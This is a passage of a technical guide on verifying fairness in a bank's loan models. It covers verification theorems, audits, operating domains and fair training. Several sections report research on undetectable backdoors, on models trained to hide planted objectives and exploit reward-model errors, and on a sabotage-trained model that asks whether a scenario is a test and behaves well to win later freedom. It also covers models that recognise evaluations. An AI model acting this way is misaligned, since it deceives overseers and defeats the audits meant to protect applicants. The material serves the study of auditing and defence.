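The adviser is finite too, as long as the bank limits the length of prompts and answers. The obstacle to verifying it is the amount of computing required, which may be greater than for simple networks. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of one simplified kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. He adds that these worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

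### Systems built to stop

The bank's agent is harder to keep within these limits. Each call to its language model ends, but the agent makes these calls in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues observe that a judge can't evaluate an output that never arrives. They propose building systems that always stop, for example with a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest a reward that falls over time, so that the loss from continuing eventually outweighs the value of any result.

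They would keep the number of possible states near 2⁸⁰, which they consider tractable, though checking that many one at a time would take nearly 40 million years at a billion per second. Requiring the system to halt is also not enough if applications can have any length. A program could read an application of n characters, run some other program for n steps, and discriminate only if the other program has halted by then. The first program always halts, but it is unbiased on every application exactly when the other program never halts. The bank therefore has to limit the length of applications as well.

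Melo and colleagues accept that halting makes a system's behaviour checkable but doesn't ensure that the system behaves well. To get good behaviour, they would start from components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This works for halting, because a system built from a finite number of layers halts if each layer does. It is harder for fairness, because two fair models can form an unfair system.

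Melo and colleagues' other suggestion, which is easier for the bank to use, is to have a judge check each output before release and replace any it disapproves of with a safe default. The bank could run every application through the scoring network twice, once with each value of the group field, then issue the decision if both runs agree and refer the application to a loan officer if they don't. The released result can't depend on the group field, whatever the network has learned. In the hand-worked example, the bank would refer applicants with incomes from 0.65 to just below 0.75. This filter doesn't catch proxies such as postcodes, and the loan officer may be biased too. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

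### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting systems to finite machines that halt moves the problem without solving it. He relies on a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot about *finite structures*, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them. One example is the complete record of a computer run that stops, including its time steps, memory cells and symbols.

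For any program, a logician can write a sentence that describes the program running and then halting. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence if and only if the program halts, so the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure if and only if the program runs forever. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore eventually identify every program that runs forever. No algorithm can do that, so no algorithm can list those sentences.

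Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations, which include computers of every size, with no upper limit. A deployer usually needs far less. The bank has one network on one kind of machine, or at most a short list of versions, and once it sets a size limit, only finitely many configurations remain. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that checking one fixed configuration is decidable, though it may take impossibly long.

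The theorem rules out any single method that works for every sentence, but people can still prove particular sentences about systems of every size. For example, the two-run filter makes decisions independent of the group field for any network that halts, however large.

Gumbau Mezquita asks for a guarantee over all finite structures because a system that modifies itself might turn into any of them. His answer to Melo and colleagues therefore depends on his argument about systems that change.

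### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that takes a program and returns its next version. He says an update *preserves* a property if the old and new versions both have it or both lack it. He proves that, for a broad class of update rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update preserves the property. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, since whether the update preserves the property depends only on what the program computes. This step appears to be correct.

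He then concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a system *already known* to have the property will still have it after the next update. That doesn't follow. In his own example, the property is answering every input, and the update makes a program answer only the input 0. No updated program answers every input, so an algorithm that always predicts "the property will be lost" is always right. The difficulty in the theorem came from finding out whether the current program has the property, but in his conclusion he assumes this is known.

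A weaker claim does hold, which is that some update rules are unpredictable even when the current system has a certificate. Suppose the property concerns only how a program treats case 1, and each update makes the program treat case 1 as it previously treated case 2. A certificate for the current version then gives no information about whether the next version will have the property, and no algorithm can predict this for every program.

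Gumbau Mezquita's best-known conclusion is likely to be that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep its certificate. The two-run filter is a counterexample. If the bank retrains the network every night but leaves the filter in place, the decisions change but stay independent of the group field. He nearly concedes this when he says that limiting a system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes can take it outside his theorem, though the system gives up some self-improvement. The bank can also keep the old version in service until it has checked the new one, which avoids the period he warns of in which a new version acts without a certificate.

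His broadest theorem concerns *bounded verification schemes*, which check a system's outputs on a finite window of inputs at each stage. A scheme is *faithful* if it certifies every system whose outputs on the window are all correct. For every faithful scheme, he constructs a sequence of systems, one for each stage, that violate the property but are still certified. Each system's outputs are correct on that stage's window and incorrect everywhere else, so the proof repeats the finite-testing argument at every stage.

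The theorem has the same exceptions as that argument. It doesn't cover tests that someone chooses at random after the system is finished, because Gumbau Mezquita fixes the windows in advance. It also doesn't cover verifiers that read the weights, because his schemes use only outputs. And it assumes unlimited inputs. If a system accepts only finitely many, a window could in principle include them all. The interval calculation covered every income from 0 to 0.6 in a few lines, contrary to his claim that any verifier that finishes must inspect a limited fragment of behaviour.

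The proof also doesn't show that its update rule treats any two programs with identical behaviour alike, as the theorem requires. This gap matters little because the misleading sequence of systems exists either way. Gumbau Mezquita calls the paper a preprint and names no journal, so there is no indication that independent reviewers have checked the proofs.

He also argues that a second AI system can't provide the missing guarantee. A supervisor able to follow everything a general system does would have to be just as general, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This assumes that the supervisor must work out the system's behaviour. Under *proof-carrying code*, the system instead has to supply a proof, which a small, fixed program can check. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the system then can't take a safe action whose proof is too complex for the checker.

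### Rulebooks for programs that agents write

An agent that writes and runs its own code comes closer to the conditions of these theorems. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, who decides whether each program may run based on its code. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

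| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output for both values of a secret | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first T steps | Yes | Yes, but it can take about T steps |

The rule about secrets has the same form as the bank's paired test, with the applicant's sex as the secret. Two applicants who have received the same letters so far may still receive different ones later, and if only one has received a letter, the other's may be on its way. The bank can solve this by counting a missing decision as a referral after ten days, so that every comparison ends.

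Time limits make all the rules decidable, since the gatekeeper can run each program until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right can't be much faster than running the program. If it were, a program could run the gatekeeper on its own code, get the verdict, and do the opposite before time ran out.

Without a time limit, any rulebook that never approves a forbidden program fails to approve a similar program, even though that program is safe. The program searches for evidence that would make the rulebook approve it, and breaks the rule if it finds any. If the search succeeded, the rulebook would be approving a forbidden program, so the search never succeeds and the program never breaks the rule. In Pérez-Acle's experiments, the omitted program was only about 940 characters longer than the rulebook's own checker.

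A bank has no use for the kind of program that impossibility proofs rely on, and ordinary programs rarely cause the same problem. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and set aside those he couldn't classify. About 1.6% broke the rule against forbidden actions, and running each program for 128 steps caught them all. He acknowledges that random programs don't show how deployed agents behave. An agent trying to get past the gatekeeper could delay a violation beyond any fixed number of steps.

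### Kolmogorov complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that verifiers must fail on sufficiently complicated cases. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Here x records a decision's input, its output and the policy the output should follow. P(x) means the decision complies with the policy.

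Hasan proves that no sound proof system can prove a statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" once n is large enough, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one of these statements and then print x. That program's length would be a constant plus roughly log n, which is less than n when n is large. K(x) would then be less than n, which contradicts the statement.

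The theorem is correct, but it doesn't imply Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify every compliant decision above some level of complexity. The unprovable part is K(x) > n, as Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974, and P(x) may still be easy to prove. Suppose x records a pair of applications and their decisions, and the policy requires the decisions to match. A program can compare the two decisions however long and irregular the applications are. It will certify every compliant pair without proving that any of them is complex.

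Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each decision instead of relying on a fixed verifier. But he defines a verifier as a fixed program that checks proofs, so his recommendation wouldn't avoid the limit if the limit were real.

### "The Alignment Trap"

Yao goes further and argues that machine learning can't be made perfectly safe. People use it for tasks whose rules they can't fully write down. Teaching a system to be safe takes examples that mark the boundaries of every rule, and people would need the full list of rules to produce them. But a short rule can cover infinitely many cases. For instance, a verifier can check the rule "changing the applicant's sex never changes the decision" without any examples. Yao's argument is stronger for biases that are hard to define, such as flattery.

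Yao also proves that deciding whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, the same kind of worst-case difficulty as verifying ReLU networks. The result extends to small error rates, but only those below the smallest non-zero rate the system could have, which is about one in 10⁹⁶ if all 320-bit inputs are equally likely. A tolerance below that amounts to requiring no errors. Yao nevertheless treats a tolerance of one in a billion as intractable for complex systems, which the proof doesn't support because the threshold gets smaller as systems grow. Testing about 3 billion random inputs without finding an error would be demanding but possible, and would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion.

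Another of Yao's theorems is that safe networks have *measure zero* in the space of all possible weights for a ReLU network, so randomly chosen weights have zero probability of producing one. This can't be right in general. The hand-worked network's scores never exceed 0.4 for incomes from 0 to 0.6, so networks with slightly different weights also refuse everyone in that range and are therefore fair over it. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold.

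Something close to Yao's claim does hold for the bank's strict rule. Suppose a network takes the group field as an input and approves applicants above some income. It treats both groups identically over the full range only if their cut-off incomes are exactly equal, and almost any non-zero weight on the group field makes the cut-offs differ. Random search would therefore hardly ever find a fair network of this kind, though an engineer can easily build one by setting that weight to zero.

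### Verifiers that reject good systems

Rice's theorem and Pérez-Acle's results rule out a method that gives the right verdict on every program. They allow a sound verifier that sometimes returns "not certified" for a good system. A verifier that rejected everything would be sound but useless, so the value of a sound verifier depends on how many useful systems it accepts.

According to Pérez-Acle, such a gatekeeper can do its job if and only if there is a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Other harmless programs can be on the list or left off. The verifier for eBPF programs, which extend an operating system's kernel, works this way, admitting only programs it can prove safe.

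Crude checks can reject many safe systems. Pérez-Acle applied one to every possible system of a simple kind. The check accepted only systems that contained no forbidden action, even in parts that could never run. It accepted 71.9% of the safe systems with three states and 47.3% of those with five. A similar check for the rule about secrets accepted 35.3% and then 10.9%. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports a different pattern for a certificate about how sensitive a text's numerical representation is to edits. The certificate was sound throughout, but its main condition held for only 20–30% of short adversarial queries, compared with 98–100% of long paragraphs.

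Rejecting safe systems makes a sound verifier less useful but not less trustworthy, because every certificate it issues is still true. Gumbau Mezquita, however, treats such rejections as a reason not to trust a verification scheme.

Designers can reduce the loss by choosing systems that the verifier can handle. If several scoring networks predict defaults about equally well, the bank can use one that passes. Choosing this way is safer with proofs than with tests, because a biased network can pass a test by luck. However many networks the bank tries, a biased one can't pass a sound verifier unless the verifier has a programming error.

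This approach isn't yet available for the adviser, because no current verifier can prove such a property for a full-sized language model. Pérez-Acle suggests writing requirements about a system's visible actions, which can be confirmed from a finite record. The bank could require the adviser to process each application a second time with the applicant's sex changed, and to record both recommendations before it releases either. An auditor could confirm from the record that it did both. The record wouldn't prove that the adviser is unbiased, since other details in the application may still reveal the applicant's sex.

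## Looking inside the model for biases that tests miss

Sampling the adviser's answers can miss a rare bias, but the bank may also have access to the model's weights or training data. If it has the weights, it can read the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes while turning a prompt into an answer. If it has the training data, it can look for anything that might have taught the model a bias.

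### Biases behind a rare trigger

A bias is hardest to find when somebody has hidden it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a *backdoor*, a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. If the company sold approvals only to White applicants, the bank's lending would favour White people, but paired tests on ordinary applications would not detect the bias.

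Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can hide a backdoor from every efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but modern cryptography depends on them.

The first construction works for any model. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered classifier behaves exactly like the original unless an application contains a valid signature. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an application on which the two classifiers differ, even by reading the weights. But an inspector with the weights may notice the signature checker in the classifier, because the construction doesn't disguise it.

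The second construction is also undetectable to an inspector who has the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of random features. They leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that most networks go through, so the result doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor in a language model from an inspector who has its weights.

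A sound verifier would never certify a network with a backdoor trigger inside the box of inputs it checks. If an efficient sound verifier could certify most honestly trained networks of some kind, it would therefore distinguish them from networks with such triggers, and a backdoor that violates the certified property could not be undetectable in networks of that kind. This is another reason for the bank to choose networks that are easy to verify.

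The other remedies that Goldwasser and colleagues consider are partial. The company could prove that it ran the training correctly, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers too, and wouldn't help a bank that relies on the company to design the training. More training by the bank may not remove the backdoor, since any network can be rebuilt so that further training leaves it unchanged. The bank could also average the classifier's outputs over slightly altered copies of each application. This neutralises triggers that make small changes, but it reduces accuracy, and a company that knows how much the bank alters the copies can design a trigger that makes larger changes.

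Hiding a trigger is harder for an attacker who can only mislabel training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a training procedure that installs a trigger from labelled examples has learned a rule for recognising it. An inspector with as many labelled examples can rerun the procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, training can't install the trigger. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, both the attacker and the inspector succeeded, and when it was hard, neither did better than chance.

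An unintended bias also usually comes from the data, so there is no cryptographic reason to expect it to be undetectable. But Kaneko's inspector starts with examples of inputs that trigger the behaviour, and a bank that has never seen a biased decision has no such examples. The result is about working out the rule behind the examples, not detecting that a rule exists.

### Auditing games

Researchers can measure how well people find unknown biases by planting one in a model and asking others to look for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an *auditing game* in 2025. They first taught a language model about errors that reward models make when they grade answers, partly through invented documents. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to conceal this. The model also came to exploit errors that it had been taught about but not trained to exploit.

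*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective. They used prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, searches of the training data, and *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into features that people can try to label. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective.

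This suggests that access matters, but four teams are too few to show how much. The training data was also unusually informative because it contained documents about the errors the model exploited. The bank's training data would more likely contain thousands of old loan decisions, with nothing to indicate which were prejudiced.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, repeats the game with AI agents as the auditors. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, and it often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. As with the human teams, success depended on interpretability tools and searches of the training data. Anthropic developed the agents on the same game, so these rates may overstate how well they would do on other models. Another Anthropic agent, which holds hundreds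 of conversations with a model in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person then had to read many transcripts.

AuditBench covers many more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained the models not to confess to them. The behaviours include flattery, agreeing with users who are wrong, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

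| What the agent could use in addition to chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that makes the target continue plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model that makes the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes the start of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing tool | 30.9% |
| "Honesty steering", which alters the target's activations | 22.3% |

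The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Honesty steering did harm because the altered models often claimed to have faults they didn't, so the agent followed false leads. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. On one set of models, the agent discovered a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without them and 8 of 16 with them. Two of the three best tools each revealed the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

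Like the bank's problem, one planted behaviour depends on who the user is. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this through chat, and none of the tools that read or alter activations helped. But when a helper made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. From this lead, the agent identified the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

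The results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, and nobody knows which group a naturally biased model would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also describes it as unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

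Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases closer to those the bank fears. They trained versions of a small language model to answer medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor then examined 163 of these models, starting with ten biased answers from each. It was best at identifying the racial bias and worst at identifying the age bias. Access to the models' internals helped it identify the racial bias, but one of the three tools made it less successful at identifying the age bias.

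Auditing from outputs alone worked best when the bias appeared in the model's written reasoning (correlation 0.79). A bank that reads only its adviser's explanations would therefore tend to find the biases that appear openly in them. Among models with the racial bias, those that kept more of their medical accuracy also revealed more about the bias in their reasoning and activations. Some of the difference between auditing tools may therefore come from damage done to the models when the biases were planted.

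### Finding a bias and proving that none remains

When an audit finds a bias, the bank can confirm it by running the model, but an audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour and the agent knew it was looking for one, so the success rates don't show what the agent would report about a model with no planted behaviour.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include such models. They trained three versions of Anthropic's Claude to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and added two versions that weren't trained to sabotage. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results and classified all five correctly.

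The automated auditor's reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but its summaries left those transcripts out, and their scores didn't visibly change the averages. The researcher found these two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Averages had also hidden individual cases in the mortgage experiment.

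The researcher estimated a more than 97% chance that each of the actual saboteurs was a saboteur, but could say only that the chance was below 50% for the two other models, because they had also raised some red flags. Even a successful audit provided much stronger evidence that a model was a saboteur than that it wasn't.

A rough calculation shows how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 20% chance that its adviser has a hidden bias, and its audit finds such biases 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a hidden bias falls to

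(0.2 × 0.42) / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8) ≈ 9.5%

If the audit finds only 22.2% of hidden biases, the chance falls to about 16%. Both figures assume that the adviser's biases would be as easy to find as planted ones, and the initial 20% is a guess. Sampling needs no such guess to bound how often a named bias occurs, but an audit can find biases nobody had thought to name, which the bank can then specify and test for.

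### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Inspecting a network can also help prove something about it. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to work out the algorithm that a network's weights implement. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such an explanation to shorten proofs about a very small transformer. The network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

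The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number that is lower by one, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. It then copies the numbers in proportion to the attention they receive.

The longest proof does not use this and runs the network on every input. A shorter one uses the network's structure. Gross and colleagues show that the network must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, which have the same largest and last numbers and contain at most three different numbers. That leaves roughly 64³, or 262,000, combinations to consider. The shortest proofs use the whole explanation and treat many of these combinations together. The table gives averages for 151 trained networks.

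| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's structure | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about 4 million times less computation than the first and guarantees nearly as much. But the guarantees weaken as the proofs get shorter, because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. For example, when Gross and colleagues simplified three of the network's matrices separately, each simplification caused only a small error. They had no short argument that the errors wouldn't reinforce one another, so they had to assume the errors would, and the resulting proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect larger networks will have the same problem, since there may be no short explanation of why errors in different layers don't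 accumulate.

The method can handle any exactly defined score, so in principle the bank could give a network one point for every counterfactual pair that gets matching decisions. A guarantee of 95% would still allow different decisions in up to 5% of pairs, so a rare bias could remain. Showing that there was no bias would require a guarantee of 100%. A lower guarantee only limits how often decisions differ, as sampling does, although the limit holds with certainty instead of 95% confidence.

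The network in these experiments has only about 8,300 weights. Researchers have since extended the method to transformers that do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and to related mathematical operations, according to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026). The main obstacle to using it on larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* explores deriving the proofs from a *crosscoder*, a second network trained to break the first one's activations down into features, but the crosscoder reconstructs those activations less accurately in deeper layers.

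Others have tried to certify the explanation instead of the whole network's performance. *BlockCert* (2025) extracts a simplified version of each block of a transformer, with a certificate of how closely it matches the original on particular prompts. Anyone with the files can check the certificate, but a close match on those prompts doesn't rule out a trigger in others. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about a single input to a range of inputs around it, through up to four layers of a synthetic transformer. It doesn't cover changes to individual words or counterfactual comparisons, and the bank would need both for its adviser.

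### Models that recognise a test

Sampling and auditing both rely on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. Random sampling doesn't ensure this if something about the prompts reveals that they are tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark with contributors from the UK government's technology department, explains that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

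In an audit of one of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained, for example, a supposed employee ordered the model to release another AI model without authorisation. Its written reasoning referred to a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and included the question "Is this real or a test?" According to that reasoning, refusing would build trust if this was a test, and could win the model more freedom for sabotage later. The model then refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour. Because the researchers had trained this model to sabotage, the example shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. They didn't test models that hide their aims or behave well whenever they detect an audit.

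Evidence suggests that ordinary models can also tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use in all six models studied, with a score above 0.7. This score is the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. The probe may partly be detecting differences in style between the two sets of prompts, and a model that represents the difference between tests and real use doesn't necessarily act on it.

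Developers publish findings on whether their models can tell when they are being tested, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* notes that some of these reports measure what a model represents internally and others measure what it writes or does. A model may detect a test without mentioning it, so a low rate of mentions is weak evidence that the model didn't notice.

The effect on a statistical bound can be large. Suppose the adviser recognises a share s of the bank's tests and always gives unbiased answers to those, but behaves normally in the rest. If it would otherwise be biased equally often in the tests it recognises and the ones it doesn't, the bound on its biased rate p after n clean tests weakens just as it does when a judge catches only a share 1 − s of the biased outputs:

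p ≤ 3/((1 − s)n), approximately

With 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1% if the adviser recognises none of them and 1% if it recognises 90%. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit. The bank would therefore need to know s, the share of tests the adviser recognises, and a probe that scores only a little above 0.7 can't measure that share well.

Some checks don't depend on s. A proof about the scoring network covers every input in the box, whether or not anything marks it as a test. For the adviser, the bank can take real applications as they arrive, change the applicant's sex, and submit the altered copies through the same channel as the originals. If the editing leaves no traces, the adviser can't tell the copies from real applications. Testing the agent this way is harder because the bank would have to create convincing bank statements, email accounts and replies from applicants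 for every test. The bank's test results are therefore likely to be least reliable for the agent, which has the most freedom to act.

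## Restricting what the system learns and where it is used

The bank can rule out a bias more easily if it restricts what the system learns and where it is used. It can send unusual applications to a loan officer, choose a simpler model, train the model to suit a particular certificate, or stop it from changing after release. Each restriction makes some property of the system easier to establish, but reduces either its accuracy or the number of applications it can handle.

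### Declaring an operating domain

An *operating domain* is a written statement of the cases a system may handle. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, may limit a car to certain roads and weather. The bank could limit its scoring network to salaried applicants whose incomes and loan amounts fall within stated ranges. A short program would check each application first and refer any that falls outside these limits to a loan officer.

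The hand-worked network's certificate covers incomes from 0 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 1. If the bank restricts the operating domain to those incomes, no automated decision can depend on the group field, even though the network is biased at some incomes in between. The loan officer has to decide all the other applications. If 40% of applicants have incomes between 0.6 and 0.8, the bank automates only 60% of its decisions.

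Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) describe a similar step in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, for a network that steers aircraft away from collisions. They considered guarantees over the whole continuous range of inputs too difficult in general, so they reduced the set of inputs that the proof had to cover. Verifiers have since become much faster on small networks, but restricting the inputs still reduces how much has to be proved.

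The range check on each application can miss incorrect numbers. If software mistakes a monthly salary for an annual one, the wrong figure may still lie within the permitted range, and the network would then refuse someone it should approve. If the software made this mistake more often for one group, the certificate would not reveal the disparity.

A certificate based on sampling is harder to enforce because it covers a population of applications, and no program can tell for certain whether a single application belongs to that population. The bank would need a detector that estimates how unusual each application is and refers the unusual ones. Suppose sampling has put an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of biased decisions for familiar applications, 5% of applications are unfamiliar, and the detector refers 90% of those and none of the familiar ones. Out of 100,000 applications, 500 unfamiliar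 ones still reach the system. If the system is biased on all 500, about 0.6% of automated decisions could be biased, six times the certified limit.

Referrals can also be unequal. If the domain requires three years of credit history in the country, the program will refer most immigrants who arrived recently to a loan officer. They will wait longer, and the officer may be prejudiced, but the certificate will remain true because it covers only the automated decisions. The bank therefore has to count both referrals and refusals by group.

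Kouskoulas and colleagues noticed another drawback in their earlier design, in which a proven fallback controller took over whenever a collision was close. The two controllers could interfere with each other and slow the aircraft's progress towards its goal. A bank with a very strict domain would have a milder version of this problem, since a long queue for the loan officer could cancel out the time that automation saves.

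### Simpler models

Deleting the race and sex fields is the simplest restriction, but it leaves proxies such as postcodes in place. A model can be unfair even when its inputs all look relevant. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, predicted the early university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their scores in nine entrance exams. On average, linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's.

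A little algebra shows how this can happen in a linear model. If w is the list of weights the model gives to the exams, the average error for men minus the average error for women is

w · (men's average scores − women's average scores) − (men's average grade − women's average grade)

The first term is the difference between men's and women's grades that the exams predict, and the second is the actual difference. If men do better in the exams but not at university, the model overpredicts men's grades relative to women's, even though gender is not one of its inputs. Adding gender to the inputs would let the model correct the error, but changing a student's gender would then change the prediction.

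In a *monotone* model, raising a feature that should help an applicant, such as income or length of repayment record, never lowers the score. If this holds for every input and the bank has deleted race, the bank can never refuse one applicant and approve another who is no better on any feature. This rules out holding Black applicants to a higher standard on the listed features, though a poor choice of features could still put them at a disadvantage.

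The bank can ensure this by forbidding negative weights. The output of a ReLU never falls as its input rises, and adding up such outputs with non-negative weights preserves this property through every layer. But this rule is stricter than necessary. The hand-worked network subtracts h₂, yet its score never falls as income rises, because the slope only drops from 2 to 1 where h₂ switches on. A verifier can establish monotonicity for networks like this one, so the bank doesn't have to exclude them. Requiring monotonicity does reduce accuracy where the real relationship changes direction. For example, having no credit card and having twelve may both be signs of risk, and a monotone model can't represent both.

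The bank could go further and use a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She thinks readable models are often no less accurate on structured data with meaningful features, though many people assume otherwise. Many different models usually fit such data about equally well, and she expects at least one of them to be simple.

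Her best-known example is a list of three rules that predicts rearrest in the Florida data about as accurately as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A reader can see without a verifier that a 19-year-old man with no record gets a different prediction from a 19-year-old woman with no record, so the list is biased under the counterfactual definition. Readability makes this kind of bias easy to find but doesn't remove it. The count of prior offences may also reflect unequal policing.

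A bank might reply that small losses of accuracy matter when it makes many decisions. *Correct-By-Construction* reports experiments with neural networks of several sizes, trained to predict income from census records. A network with a single hidden layer of 16 units was 0.09 percentage points less accurate than the standard one, which had five hidden layers. A network with about 8.4 million parameters reached 84.9%, compared with 83.2% for the standard one. On a million applications, a gain of that size would mean about 17,000 more correct predictions. Because the experiments used only neural networks, they don't directly test Rudin's claim about readable models, but they suggest that a very small model can achieve most of the accuracy possible on such data.

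Rudin also accepts that a good simple model can take more expertise and computing to find. Her argument is strongest for data like the scoring network's ten inputs. It gives the bank little help with the adviser, because the words in a letter aren't a short list of meaningful features.

### Training a network to stay fair

*Correct-By-Construction* aims to produce a network that needs no fairness check after training. The researchers start with weights so close to zero that the network hardly distinguishes between people. They use a verifier to prove that changing the protected attribute never changes this initial network's decision. The proof took between 2 and 38 minutes on six datasets.

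Training then has to make the network accurate without letting it depend on the attribute. The method uses *randomised response*, a technique that survey researchers developed for sensitive questions. Each time training uses a person's record, it keeps the true value of the attribute with probability p and otherwise substitutes another value at random. For an attribute with k possible values,

p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1)

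If γ is 0 and the attribute has two values, p is one half, so the recorded sex is equally likely to be either value. The method searches for a γ at which the effects of the different values on the relevant weights cancel out on average.

| Prediction (attribute) | Decisions that ignore the attribute, ordinary training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (gender) | 96.4% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
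| Bank marketing (age) | 84.2% | 89.0% | 88.5% |
| German credit risk (gender) | 87.0% | 75.5% | 75.0% |
| Reoffending (race) | 90.1% | 72.5% | 67.8% |
| Patient mortality (gender) | 64.1% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Passing the bar exam (gender) | 25.6% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

With the new method, changing the attribute altered no decision in any test set. Average accuracy across the nine combinations of dataset and attribute fell from 80.8% to 80.2%, but accuracy in predicting reoffending fell by almost five points. The German credit data is closest to the bank's problem, though its test set has only 200 people. The half-point drop in accuracy there amounts to one person, and finding no changed decisions among 200 people shows only that fewer than about 1.5% of similar cases would get a different decision if the attribute were changed.

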